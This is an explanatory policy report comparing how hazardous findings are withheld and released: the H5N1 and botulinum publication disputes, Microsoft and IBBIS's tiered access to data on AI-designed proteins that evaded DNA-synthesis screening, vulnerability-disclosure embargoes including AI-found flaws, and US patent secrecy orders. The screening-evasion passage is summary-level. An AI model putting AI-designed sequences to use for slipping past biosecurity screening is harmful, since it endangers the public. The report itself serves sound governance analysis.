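Countries with H5N1 had a more basic complaint, that Americans would decide who could read research on a threat those countries lived with. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the NSABB chair replied that the board never meant to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. That was true of the proposal as the board wrote it, but without an access system, redaction would have kept the details from those people anyway, as the critics feared.

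Both sides had reason to regret that the attempt at secrecy came so late. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt can backfire, because ill-intentioned readers can learn from a public argument over release which work experts find frightening. Fouchier had already presented his result, and the dispute kept it in the news for months. On the day the March meeting opened, the US government announced a policy requiring agencies to check from the start whether certain research with dangerous pathogens could be misused. Keim objected that the policy did not require disinterested reviewers.

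Some observers thought the board was not disinterested enough. NIH had funded both flu studies, managed NSABB and paid for many of its members' research. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about offending a funder, but said he voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

### The withheld botulinum sequence

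The editors of the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* went further than NSABB by publishing the California papers without the toxin's gene sequence and without firmly requiring that anyone else be given it. They later said they had expected the researchers who found the toxin to share the data and the bacterium with reputable scientists, but the researchers did not.

At first the bacterium mattered more than the sequence, because a laboratory could use it to test whether existing antitoxins worked. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reconstructed events from interviews and internal emails. The CDC first asked for the bacterium in 2011. In May 2012 Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, met officials from the CDC, NIH, the Defense Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). According to an army scientist at the meeting, everyone from the government wanted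 the bacterium. By September an NIH official wrote that he was ready to "declare defeat". The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

Before the end of that year, the CDC knew that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against the new toxin. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explained that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the part antibodies recognise was close enough to one of them for the antitoxin to block it. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, a later study of the toxin, still counts only the seven types known before 2013.

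If California had sent the bacterium when the CDC first asked, the government would probably have known all this before the papers appeared. The journal said it withheld the sequence because no antitoxin existed. An earlier test would have removed that reason and prevented a false alarm.

Outside scientists had only the published papers to argue from. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, whose requests for the material had failed, pointed out that combinations of existing antitoxins had protected mice in the California team's experiments. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, took this as a sign that the toxin was a hybrid, and questioned whether anyone had checked that the study's antitoxins worked. He was right that it was a hybrid, but he could not prove it without the sequence or the bacterium.

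The secrecy had other drawbacks. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise the toxin in patients. Lewis and colleagues add that withholding the material severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment, even though its release was supposed to wait for one.

The benefits are harder to measure. Arnon feared that a hostile state could use the sequence, and pointed Rummel to reports about Iran. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would help anyone build a weapon. Lewis and colleagues judged that the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon for terrorists rather than a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure may be better on balance.

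Arnon's department wrongly told the media that federal officials had advised him to withhold the sequence, then retracted the claim and apologised. The department later said in Arnon's defence that it did not normally make discoveries that mattered to national security and had chosen to be careful.

Arnon's emails, which NPR obtained under California's Public Records Act, also show how hard it can be for a public body to keep a secret. He warned the journal that anyone could request the sequence under the same Act, and encouraged its editors to write in support of withholding it in case of a legal dispute. His team feared hackers, so it deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives.

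One of the journal's reviewers had suggested the simpler course of waiting a year or two, until a countermeasure existed, and then publishing everything. The reviewer agreed that publishing the sequence at once was too risky, but thought the paper was of little use without it. Government scientists published the sequence 14 months after the California papers. Waiting would have delayed the warning, but it would also have given other laboratories time to discover that the warning was mistaken, if they had the bacterium.

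In a December 2013 editorial, written while all this was still unknown, Casadevall and colleagues, including Keim, Osterholm and Imperiale, cited the California papers as evidence that redaction could work. They called it "a feasible option for some", according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*. They were right that a journal could leave out a sequence. The same had been true of the flu papers, but in neither case did anyone get the withheld part to the people who needed it.

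### How Microsoft and IBBIS share the rest

Microsoft's hazardous finding was a weakness in the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The researchers used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and four developers of screening software checked whether their programs would catch them. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the programs missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the developers updated the programs, each missed only a few percent.

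That remaining few percent is a good reason to keep some of the data restricted. A software flaw that everyone has fixed is usually safe to describe, but a full set of the designs could still show an attacker which ones get through.

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team settled on tiered access through IBBIS. The lowest tier contains summaries that pose little risk, the middle tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contains the software most useful for repeating the work. IBBIS's expert committee vets each applicant.

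Microsoft intended its endowment to fund the programme in perpetuity, an idea it copied from a Stanford University project that is meant to study AI for a hundred years. The endowment matters because a holder that runs out of money may have to abandon the data or hand it to someone less careful. It also spares IBBIS from having to persuade a government each year that the programme is worth paying for.

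The rules for release are less definite. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, but Microsoft's account gives no review date or risk threshold for doing so. If screening software improves until it catches nearly all the designs, the case for release will be strong. Otherwise, the material could stay restricted indefinitely.

AIChE, the professional body for American chemical engineers, calls IBBIS a neutral third party. IBBIS is certainly more independent than a finder that keeps its own data. But it decides who may check the paper, and one of its employees, Tessa Alexanian, helped to write it, as did employees of several companies with an interest in DNA screening. After the botulinum affair, Keim had asked for a holder with no conflict of interest, and IBBIS does not quite meet that standard. An outside panel to hear appeals from rejected applicants would help.

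Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long a decision takes. Those figures would show whether a sceptical laboratory could get the data in weeks or would face something like the CDC's two-year wait for the California bacterium.

### What had changed since 2012

| | H5N1 papers | Botulinum papers | Protein-design paper |
|---|---|---|---|
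| **Withheld part** | Methods and data, as first proposed | The toxin's gene sequence | Sensitive data and code |
| **Holder** | Nobody agreed to take it on | The finders | IBBIS |
| **Vetted readers** | Flu researchers and health officials, in principle | Almost nobody | Applicants approved by a committee |
| **Defence available at publication** | Inadequate for a pandemic | An antitoxin that worked, though nobody had shown it | Updated screening software, widely adopted |
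| **Release condition** | None | A countermeasure | Lower risk, with no date |
| **What happened** | Both journals published in 2012 | Other scientists published the sequence after 14 months | *Science* published, with tiered access to the rest |

Microsoft's team did things in a better order, finding a holder, providing the money and writing the rules before the paper came out. The editors of *Science* approved the arrangement as part of accepting the paper. In 2011 the board recommended a system that did not exist. Two finished papers then sat with their journals while the government tried to create one, and each month of delay made full publication look more attractive.

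The 2025 team also had an easier problem. Developers of screening software needed its finding most urgently, and they had received what they needed during ten months of confidential work. Most other readers were researchers who wanted to check or extend the study, and they could wait for a committee. In 2012 the intended readers included health officials in every country where H5N1 was spreading. Giving the data to a private nonprofit also avoided a difficulty that had troubled both Collins and Arnon, because such organizations are generally outside the freedom-of-information laws that bind public agencies.

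Export control is harder to dismiss. Microsoft's account does not mention licences or explain how IBBIS would handle an applicant from another country. The exemption for basic research depends on sharing results openly, which tiered access does not do. The Microsoft arrangement therefore does not show that a body like IBBIS could have made restricted publication work for the flu papers. Even a well-funded holder with good rules would have had to send methods for making a dangerous virus to public laboratories abroad, some in countries that distrusted American control of the data.

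Tiered access also doesn't answer the WHO participants' point that an expert can work out what is missing. Other people have access to AI tools for designing proteins, and they can learn from the published paper that such tools can defeat screening. This is tolerable because screening now catches most of the designs. The botulinum papers could have provided similar reassurance if anyone had tested the antitoxin first.

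Some biosecurity experts now want to apply the same approach to the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify that someone meets them. The WHO meeting in 2012 could only list these as questions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside a policy paper in *Science* about access to biological data. One advantage of controlling a tool rather than a document is that the provider may be able to see how people use it, whereas the holder of a paper has only a vetted reader's signature to rely on once that person has read the methods section.

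## Embargoes on software vulnerabilities

People who find a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, report it privately to whoever can fix it and usually say at the start when they will make it public. Microsoft and IBBIS set no such date for opening their restricted data.

### From private report to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software or, if it is open-source, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. The company or maintainers acknowledge the report, confirm that the flaw is real and write a patch, an update that removes it. The finder gives users some time to install the patch and then publishes the technical details. If the deadline for a patch passes without one, the finder normally publishes anyway.

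*Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes the main alternatives. Under discretionary disclosure, the vendor decides whether to tell the public about the flaw. Most bug bounty programmes, which pay for reports, still require this. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once, often without warning the vendor. Finders turned to full disclosure when they got tired of vendors ignoring their reports or hiding the flaws.

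The deadline exists because a vendor that thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Before it existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now publishes after 90 days, and by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within that deadline. One vendor responded 40% faster, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

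These figures probably overstate how much a deadline would help everyone. The team is judging its own policy, and it acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying work on other people's reports.

When a vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes its record of the bug and labels it overdue. The team argues that this helps attackers little in the short term, because one report usually covers only part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws to use. This argument was good when the remaining work needed an expert, but is weaker now that AI tools can often generate a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the bug), according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*.

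### Four clocks

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has had a 45-day deadline since it announced one on a security mailing list (CERT/CC, 2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes even if there is no patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allows 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the shortest limit, 14 days, for private mailing lists on which the makers of Linux and similar systems prepare updates together. Anthropic will shorten its own deadlines on 1 January 2027 under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

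| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Linux distributors' list | Anthropic, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 45 days | 90 days | 14 days, preferably under 7 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| **If attackers already use the flaw** | Usually sooner | 7 days | No separate limit | 7 days |
| **Extension** | Negotiable | 14 days, if a fix is on the way | None | 14 days, if a fix is on the way |
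| **Full details after a patch** | No set wait | 30 days later | At once, though attack code can wait up to 30 days | About 30 days later |
| **Early notice to the public** | None | Within about a week | None | A hash commitment and a severity rating |

The deadline is still 90 days for reports that Anthropic sends before 2027. Other organisations set their own deadlines. For example, VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days with no extensions.

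Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw in Pinhole, an invented photo program, on 1 March 2027. Under Project Zero's rules, the deadline is 30 May. By about 8 March the team announces that it has reported a flaw in Pinhole, without describing it. Pinhole's developers have a fix ready on 10 April and send it privately to the Linux distributors. They propose to go public on 17 April, which is within the distributors' limit of 24 April. The patch comes out on 17 April, 47 days after the report, and Project Zero publishes the details on 17 May.

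If the developers had no fix by 30 May, Project Zero would publish that day. If they promised one by 13 June, the team could wait and publish on 29 June.

The same developers would miss the other deadlines. CERT/CC would be due to publish on 15 April, two days before the patch, unless the developers had negotiated a later date. Anthropic's deadline would be 31 March, or 14 April with its usual extension.

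Project Zero's early notice is the newest part of its policy. When a company fixes a flaw in a component, other companies that use it in their products still have to adopt the fix, and they often do not know that one is coming. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Of the four layers, the public learns only the finding's existence. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, because everyone already knows that complex software contains flaws.

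The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed 44 open reports within their deadlines, 30 of them about one vendor's image software. A single entry reveals little, but 30 about the same kind of software show an attacker where flaws are being found, which is an attention hazard. The list also shows which vendors are slow to fix flaws. Six reports were past their deadline and unfixed, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products.

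### When many vendors share a flaw

Many products can contain the same faulty component. If one vendor releases a patch early, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it against the other vendors' customers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC tries to prevent this by helping all the vendors prepare to release their patches on the same day.

The coordinator checks the report, decides whether to take the case, and identifies and contacts the affected vendors. It tells them when it plans to publish and negotiates if some need longer. A flaw in a shared technical standard, for instance, takes longer to fix than one in a single program. CERT/CC also gives the details in advance to trusted people who can help, including experts, unaffected vendors and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. When it publishes, it includes vendors' statements even if they disagree with its assessment.

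By default, Google Project Zero refuses to share vulnerability reports with third parties, because in its experience wider sharing leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It has made exceptions to its disclosure deadline for problems that affected much of the industry. One pair of processor flaws stayed under embargo for 216 days.

The Linux distributors' lists have strict rules to reduce the risk of leaks. Members can tell only those colleagues who need to work on the fix, and cannot hint at the flaw to anyone else. A member that leaks must report it urgently and investigate. To join, a distributor needs at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within ten days, since early warning is of little use to a slow one. Embargoes often run close to the 14-day limit. According to the list's statistics, one in February 2026 lasted 11.7 days,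 and another, which ended in March, lasted 14.2.

Groups also start counting an embargo at different times. The security team for the kernel, the core of Linux, will delay releasing a finished fix for up to 7 days, or exceptionally 14. The distributors count from the first message they receive, whether or not a fix exists. A finder who wrote to both groups at once could therefore have to publish before the kernel developers had finished a fix, so Linux kernel documentation advises finders not to contact the distributors until the developers have accepted one.

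Even that may not keep the secret, because the kernel's code is public. In one 2026 case, a researcher fixed a flaw in public without drawing attention to it, and explained its security impact only to a closed group of Linux engineers. Someone outside the group noticed the change, understood what it meant and published, which ended the embargo.

### Governments that must be told

Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. A person who finds a vulnerability generally cannot publish it before a patch is available, and cannot give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

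Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An employee had reported a serious flaw to the foreign maintainers of a widely used open-source program, as ordinary coordinated disclosure calls for, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

The European Union's version is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for a final report. The first two run from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, and the third from when a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity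 agency.

The national team normally passes the report on without delay to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale. It can wait for security reasons, but only as long as strictly necessary, for example while the finder and manufacturer are still in coordinated disclosure. In the most sensitive cases, if the manufacturer raises specified security concerns, even ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the attack.

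In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists objected in an open letter that dozens of agencies would gain access to a running list of products with unpatched flaws. Hackers could steal the list, and governments could use it for spying. The specialists wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix was available.

The main reply is that the European list is short, contains only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and requires very little detail in the first warning. Early reports also let officials warn other potential victims sooner. This reply is fair but incomplete, because most other attackers don't yet know about a flaw that one group is exploiting, and a stolen report could spread it. The objection is much stronger against the Chinese rules, which require vendors to report flaws to the government within two days, even if no attacker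 has found them and no fix exists. The Chinese ministry therefore has to be trusted with nearly every flaw the country's vendors know about.

In July 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse where open-source groups and infrastructure operators can pool their findings, remove duplicates and decide which patches to distribute first. Any findings it holds before a patch exists will need the same protection.

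### Anthropic's backlog

A company can also build up a large store of unpatched flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source programs itself. It reports what it finds to the maintainers and publishes running totals. On 2 November 2026, the Anthropic dashboard gave these:

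| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows do not form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Review and patching were the two obvious bottlenecks. Reviewers had looked at about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the reports they received.

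By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. By November that share had risen to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a security company, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the same figure. VulnCheck counted entries in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, whereas the dashboard's 629 is the total number of patches released after Anthropic's reports. The dashboard total is the better guide to how much has been repaired, but outsiders can check less of it.

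KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's review with the dashboard and accepted only part of the criticism. It pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, neither count includes the flaw.

VulnCheck also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, given that the ledger marked 1,654 findings as duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The figure is a reasonable measure of whether the model imagined a flaw, but a poor measure of whether a maintainer needed the report. The duplicates are repeat findings of bugs Anthropic had already found, and some reached maintainers before anyone noticed.

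Reports without human review fare worse. Anthropic offers maintainers a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends them its models' findings directly. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. *Policy Pulse* also cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities published across all software in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

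In November Anthropic nevertheless decided to allow them less time. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a 90-day embargo made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Models can also help write patches. The company says it will supply a patch or workaround where possible and agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project.

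Anthropic also disclosed in the announcement that it had missed its old deadline and was still holding some critical and high-severity reports that were more than 90 days old. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will begin publishing the reports in January 2027. Waiting may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but they have little reason to hurry if the finder does not enforce its deadline.

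Whether 30 days is realistic depends on the software. Of the 57 closed reports on Project Zero's 2026 list, 38 took more than 30 days. Most of the slow ones involved phones, chips or commercial software. The reports to the Linux kernel and to FreeType, an open-source program for displaying text, all closed within 31 days. The slower vendors had been given 90 days, so some could perhaps have moved faster. Anthropic's shorter deadline will apply to a good deal of open-source software, where it looks more achievable as long as maintainers don't face dozens of reports at once.

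### Whether an AI-found flaw needs an embargo

Some maintainers want to drop the embargo altogether. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 discussion on a public security mailing list, Stanley (2026) asked whether secrecy still made sense for flaws found with large language models. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and said the projects' private procedures were already "bursting at the seams".

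Clemens Lang, who works on security at the Linux company Red Hat, gave evidence for this when he replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for such flaws. If another honest researcher finds the flaw, the maintainer gets a duplicate report, but if a criminal finds it, users come under attack while the maintainer is still keeping it secret. Private work is also slower because fewer people can help.

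Tarreau (2026), a kernel developer, had already begun to work this way, releasing fixes promptly and leaving unnecessary details out of the public description. He thought it mattered little whether the finder had used a powerful model, because a determined attacker could run a small one repeatedly.

Dahlman (2026) disagreed, arguing that a flaw someone finds with a small model on a home computer is very different from one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars. Language models had also made flaws cheaper to find, but not equally cheap to fix. Dahlman expected that dropping the embargo would constantly interrupt maintainers without producing fixes any sooner. Dahlman was also sceptical that AI companies might train their models on private reports and so reveal them to other users, because training a new model takes much longer than the 14 days for which the distributors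 keep a flaw secret.

In May, the kernel developers had a similar argument in *Documentation* (2026), a discussion of their reporting rules. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating every flaw found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau mostly agreed, having seen up to three reports of the same bug within two days. He wanted an exception for the rare finder whose work nobody else was likely to repeat, but noted that most finders wrongly believed they were that person.

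Peisach (2026) objected that a flaw anyone could find is still not known to everyone, and that publication alerts people who would never have looked, which is the attention hazard again. Duplicate reports show that several people looking for flaws found the same one, but not how many attackers were looking. Peisach asked whether the change could at least be temporary, since any program contains a finite number of bugs.

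The kernel developers largely adopted Torvalds's position. Under their rules, anyone who used AI to find a bug should now treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". But finders should not publish a reproducer, which is the part that would save an attacker the most work. They can say that they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks.

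GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from 1 August 2026. It considered immediate publication too extreme and unkind to maintainers. Its maintainers usually fixed a flaw within three weeks or not at all, so the last two months of secrecy achieved little. Outside contributors also sometimes helped with neglected flaws once they were public.

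The kernel's rule is sensible for a program that many people are searching with the same tools. It is a poor fit for a flaw that only an expensive or unreleased model can find, because an embargo still gives defenders a head start, though perhaps of only a few months. *Policy Pulse* cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which the leading models that anyone can download performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models had four to five months earlier. A 90-day embargo would use up most of that time, which is a better argument for Anthropic's 30-day embargo than for none.

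Someone also has to keep track of embargoed reports and their deadlines. At GNOME, one person had done this since 2020, using a wiki page. In July 2026 that person announced that they were tired of the work and would stop tracking new reports in November, and nobody had yet agreed to take over.

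## Patent secrecy orders

A US patent secrecy order expires after one year, but the agency that requested it can have it renewed any number of times. A software embargo, by contrast, normally ends on a date announced by whoever found the flaw, whether or not the vendor is ready. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 US patent secrecy orders were in force.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for telling the public how to make the invention. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) usually publishes an application 18 months after the inventor first files it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication if it would harm national security, even if the inventor worked alone with private money. The Act covers only people who apply for patents, so a scientist who makes the same discovery and sends it to a journal doesn't need permission under it.

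### From application to order

The Patent Office screens every application on arrival and refers any that might affect national security to the appropriate agencies, according to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*. Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner for Patents, said in a court declaration that administering the Act took "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025).

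The Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (2017), sets two tests for a secrecy order, depending on who owns the invention. If the government has a property interest in it, perhaps because it paid for the research, the agency concerned needs only to believe that publication might harm national security. If the invention is private, the Patent Office decides which applications defence agencies inspect, and one of those agencies has to conclude that publication would harm national security. Everyone who reads a private application signs a dated acknowledgement. Once either test is met, the Commissioner must issue the order.

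An order covers the invention itself, so the inventor cannot describe it in a journal or sales brochure. Its other restrictions depend on its type. The table combines definitions from USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) with counts from *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a compilation of official figures by the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists.

| Type | Used for | What the inventor may do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
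|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | Critical technology with military or space uses | Use it in business and seek patents in specified allied countries, but not export it unlawfully | 145 |
| **II** | Classified or classifiable material whose owner has a Defense Department security agreement | Share it as the rules for classified information allow | 103 |
| **III** | Everything else, including requests from outside the Defense Department | Tell nobody new without the Commissioner's written consent, though a permit often relaxes this | 108 |

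Some people may already know about the invention when the order arrives. The inventor has to warn any Americans among them about the order and the penalties. The inventor must not tell any foreigners among them about the order, and has to report their names to the Patent Office instead. This restriction makes sense if an adversary can learn which inventions matter from an attempt to keep them secret.

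The Patent Office deletes a patent application under a secrecy order from its image files and keeps it on paper, according to USPTO's *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings* (2022). Examiners with security clearances assess it in a secure location. If it qualifies for a patent, the office doesn't grant one until the order ends.

The Act also stops inventors from avoiding secrecy orders by applying abroad first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to seek a foreign patent, unless six months have passed since they filed a US application and no secrecy order applies. The US application counts as a request for the licence. An inventor who applies abroad without a required licence loses the right to a US patent, unless it was an honest mistake and the invention was not sensitive.

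### Renewal, appeal and compensation

An inventor under a secrecy order can ask for permission to tell a particular person about the invention, for a change in the order's terms, or for the order to be lifted. Sometimes the agency agrees to lift it if the inventor cuts the sensitive material from the application. This works only if a skilled reader could still make the invention from what is left, as patent law requires.

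The Patent Office forwards these petitions to the defence agency for a decision. An inventor whose petition to end the order fails has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. Few inventors file these petitions. The Patent Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates five petitions a year to end an order and 20 to change one or allow disclosure of the invention, compared with about 7,000 requests for a fast foreign-filing licence. Cost is probably not the main reason, since the office estimates that a petition to end an order takes three hours of a lawyer's time, or $1,341.

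A secrecy order that isn't lifted expires after a year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, the order needs no yearly decision and lasts until a year after the war or six months after the emergency. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force automatically until 1979.

Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then forfeits any claim against the government.

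An inventor can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. They can file the claim once the Patent Office has told them that, without the order, their patent application would succeed. The two sides can settle for any amount. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for more.

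Inventors who could not show an invention to customers have difficulty proving what it would have earned. In 1980, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that lost financing, lost licensing deals and blocked demonstrations could support a claim. After a trial, the inventor still got nothing because the evidence of loss was speculative, according to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law. In 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued over an Air Force secrecy order, and they settled the next year for $63,000.

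### What the totals show

The public learns little beyond the yearly totals, which agencies requested the orders, and how many orders were imposed on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* collects a few further documents, including lists of formerly secret applications that became patents. Six applications did so in fiscal 2014 and three in fiscal 2015. The Federation reported that the Patent Office, when asked, had no record of any invention released in 2018 becoming a patent.

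| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 36 | 5,579 | 15 |
| 2016 | 121 | 20 | 5,680 | 49 |
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 | 39 |
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 | 43 |
| 2019 | 88 | 2 | 5,878 | 48 |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
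| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

At the end of fiscal 2014, 5,520 secrecy orders were in force. Over the next three years the government added 348 and rescinded 84, bringing the total to 5,784. On average, it rescinded 0.5% of the standing orders each year and renewed the rest. If that rate stayed constant, about 90% of the orders from any one year would still be in force 20 years later, and it would take nearly 140 years to rescind half of them.

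The rescission rate rose to about 1.3% in 2018, when the government rescinded 77 orders, and then fell almost to zero. From 2019 to 2022 the government rescinded 16 of nearly 6,000 orders. The Act lets an agency renew an order each year only if it decides that secrecy is still necessary, but these figures look much more like renewal by default. Military technology can stay sensitive for decades, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that agencies skip the reviews. But it would be surprising if they reviewed nearly 6,000 inventions in 2021 and found that every one still had to be secret.

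Agencies have been less reluctant to rescind secrecy orders in the past. They rescinded 81 in fiscal 2006, about 1.6% of the total at the time. The number in force had also fallen by about 1,000 between 1993 and 2005.

The jump to 356 new orders in 2024 has no public explanation. The Navy asked for 168 of them and the Air Force for 113. Older descriptions of the programme are now misleading, and in 2025 IPWatchdog still gave a figure of about 50 orders a year.

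### Szilard and the cryptographers

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and the next year he applied for a British patent on it. He wanted the patent kept secret because he saw that the idea could lead to bombs. British law allowed this if the inventor assigned the patent to the armed services. The War Office saw no reason to keep it secret, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and it stayed secret until 1949.

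Szilard at least chose who would keep his patent secret, as a depositor chooses an escrow holder. But the secrecy protected less than he had hoped. By 1939, after others had discovered uranium fission, physicists in several countries could see that a chain reaction might be possible, and Szilard had to ask them to keep quiet.

In April 1978 the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two civilian encryption devices at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed one, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented the other, a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

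Secrecy orders were a poor way to control academic cryptography because researchers could publish papers without seeking patents. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system instead, in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. NSABB also relied on persuasion with the bird flu papers three decades later.

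In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on an identification scheme by Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The scheme used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people prove their identity without revealing the secret that establishes it. The inventors had already described their work at scientific meetings. The order was especially awkward because it restricted what the inventors, who were themselves foreigners, could tell other foreigners. The government soon withdrew it. Under current rules, the Army should not see such an application, because the Patent Office no longer shows defence agencies applications for inventions made abroad.

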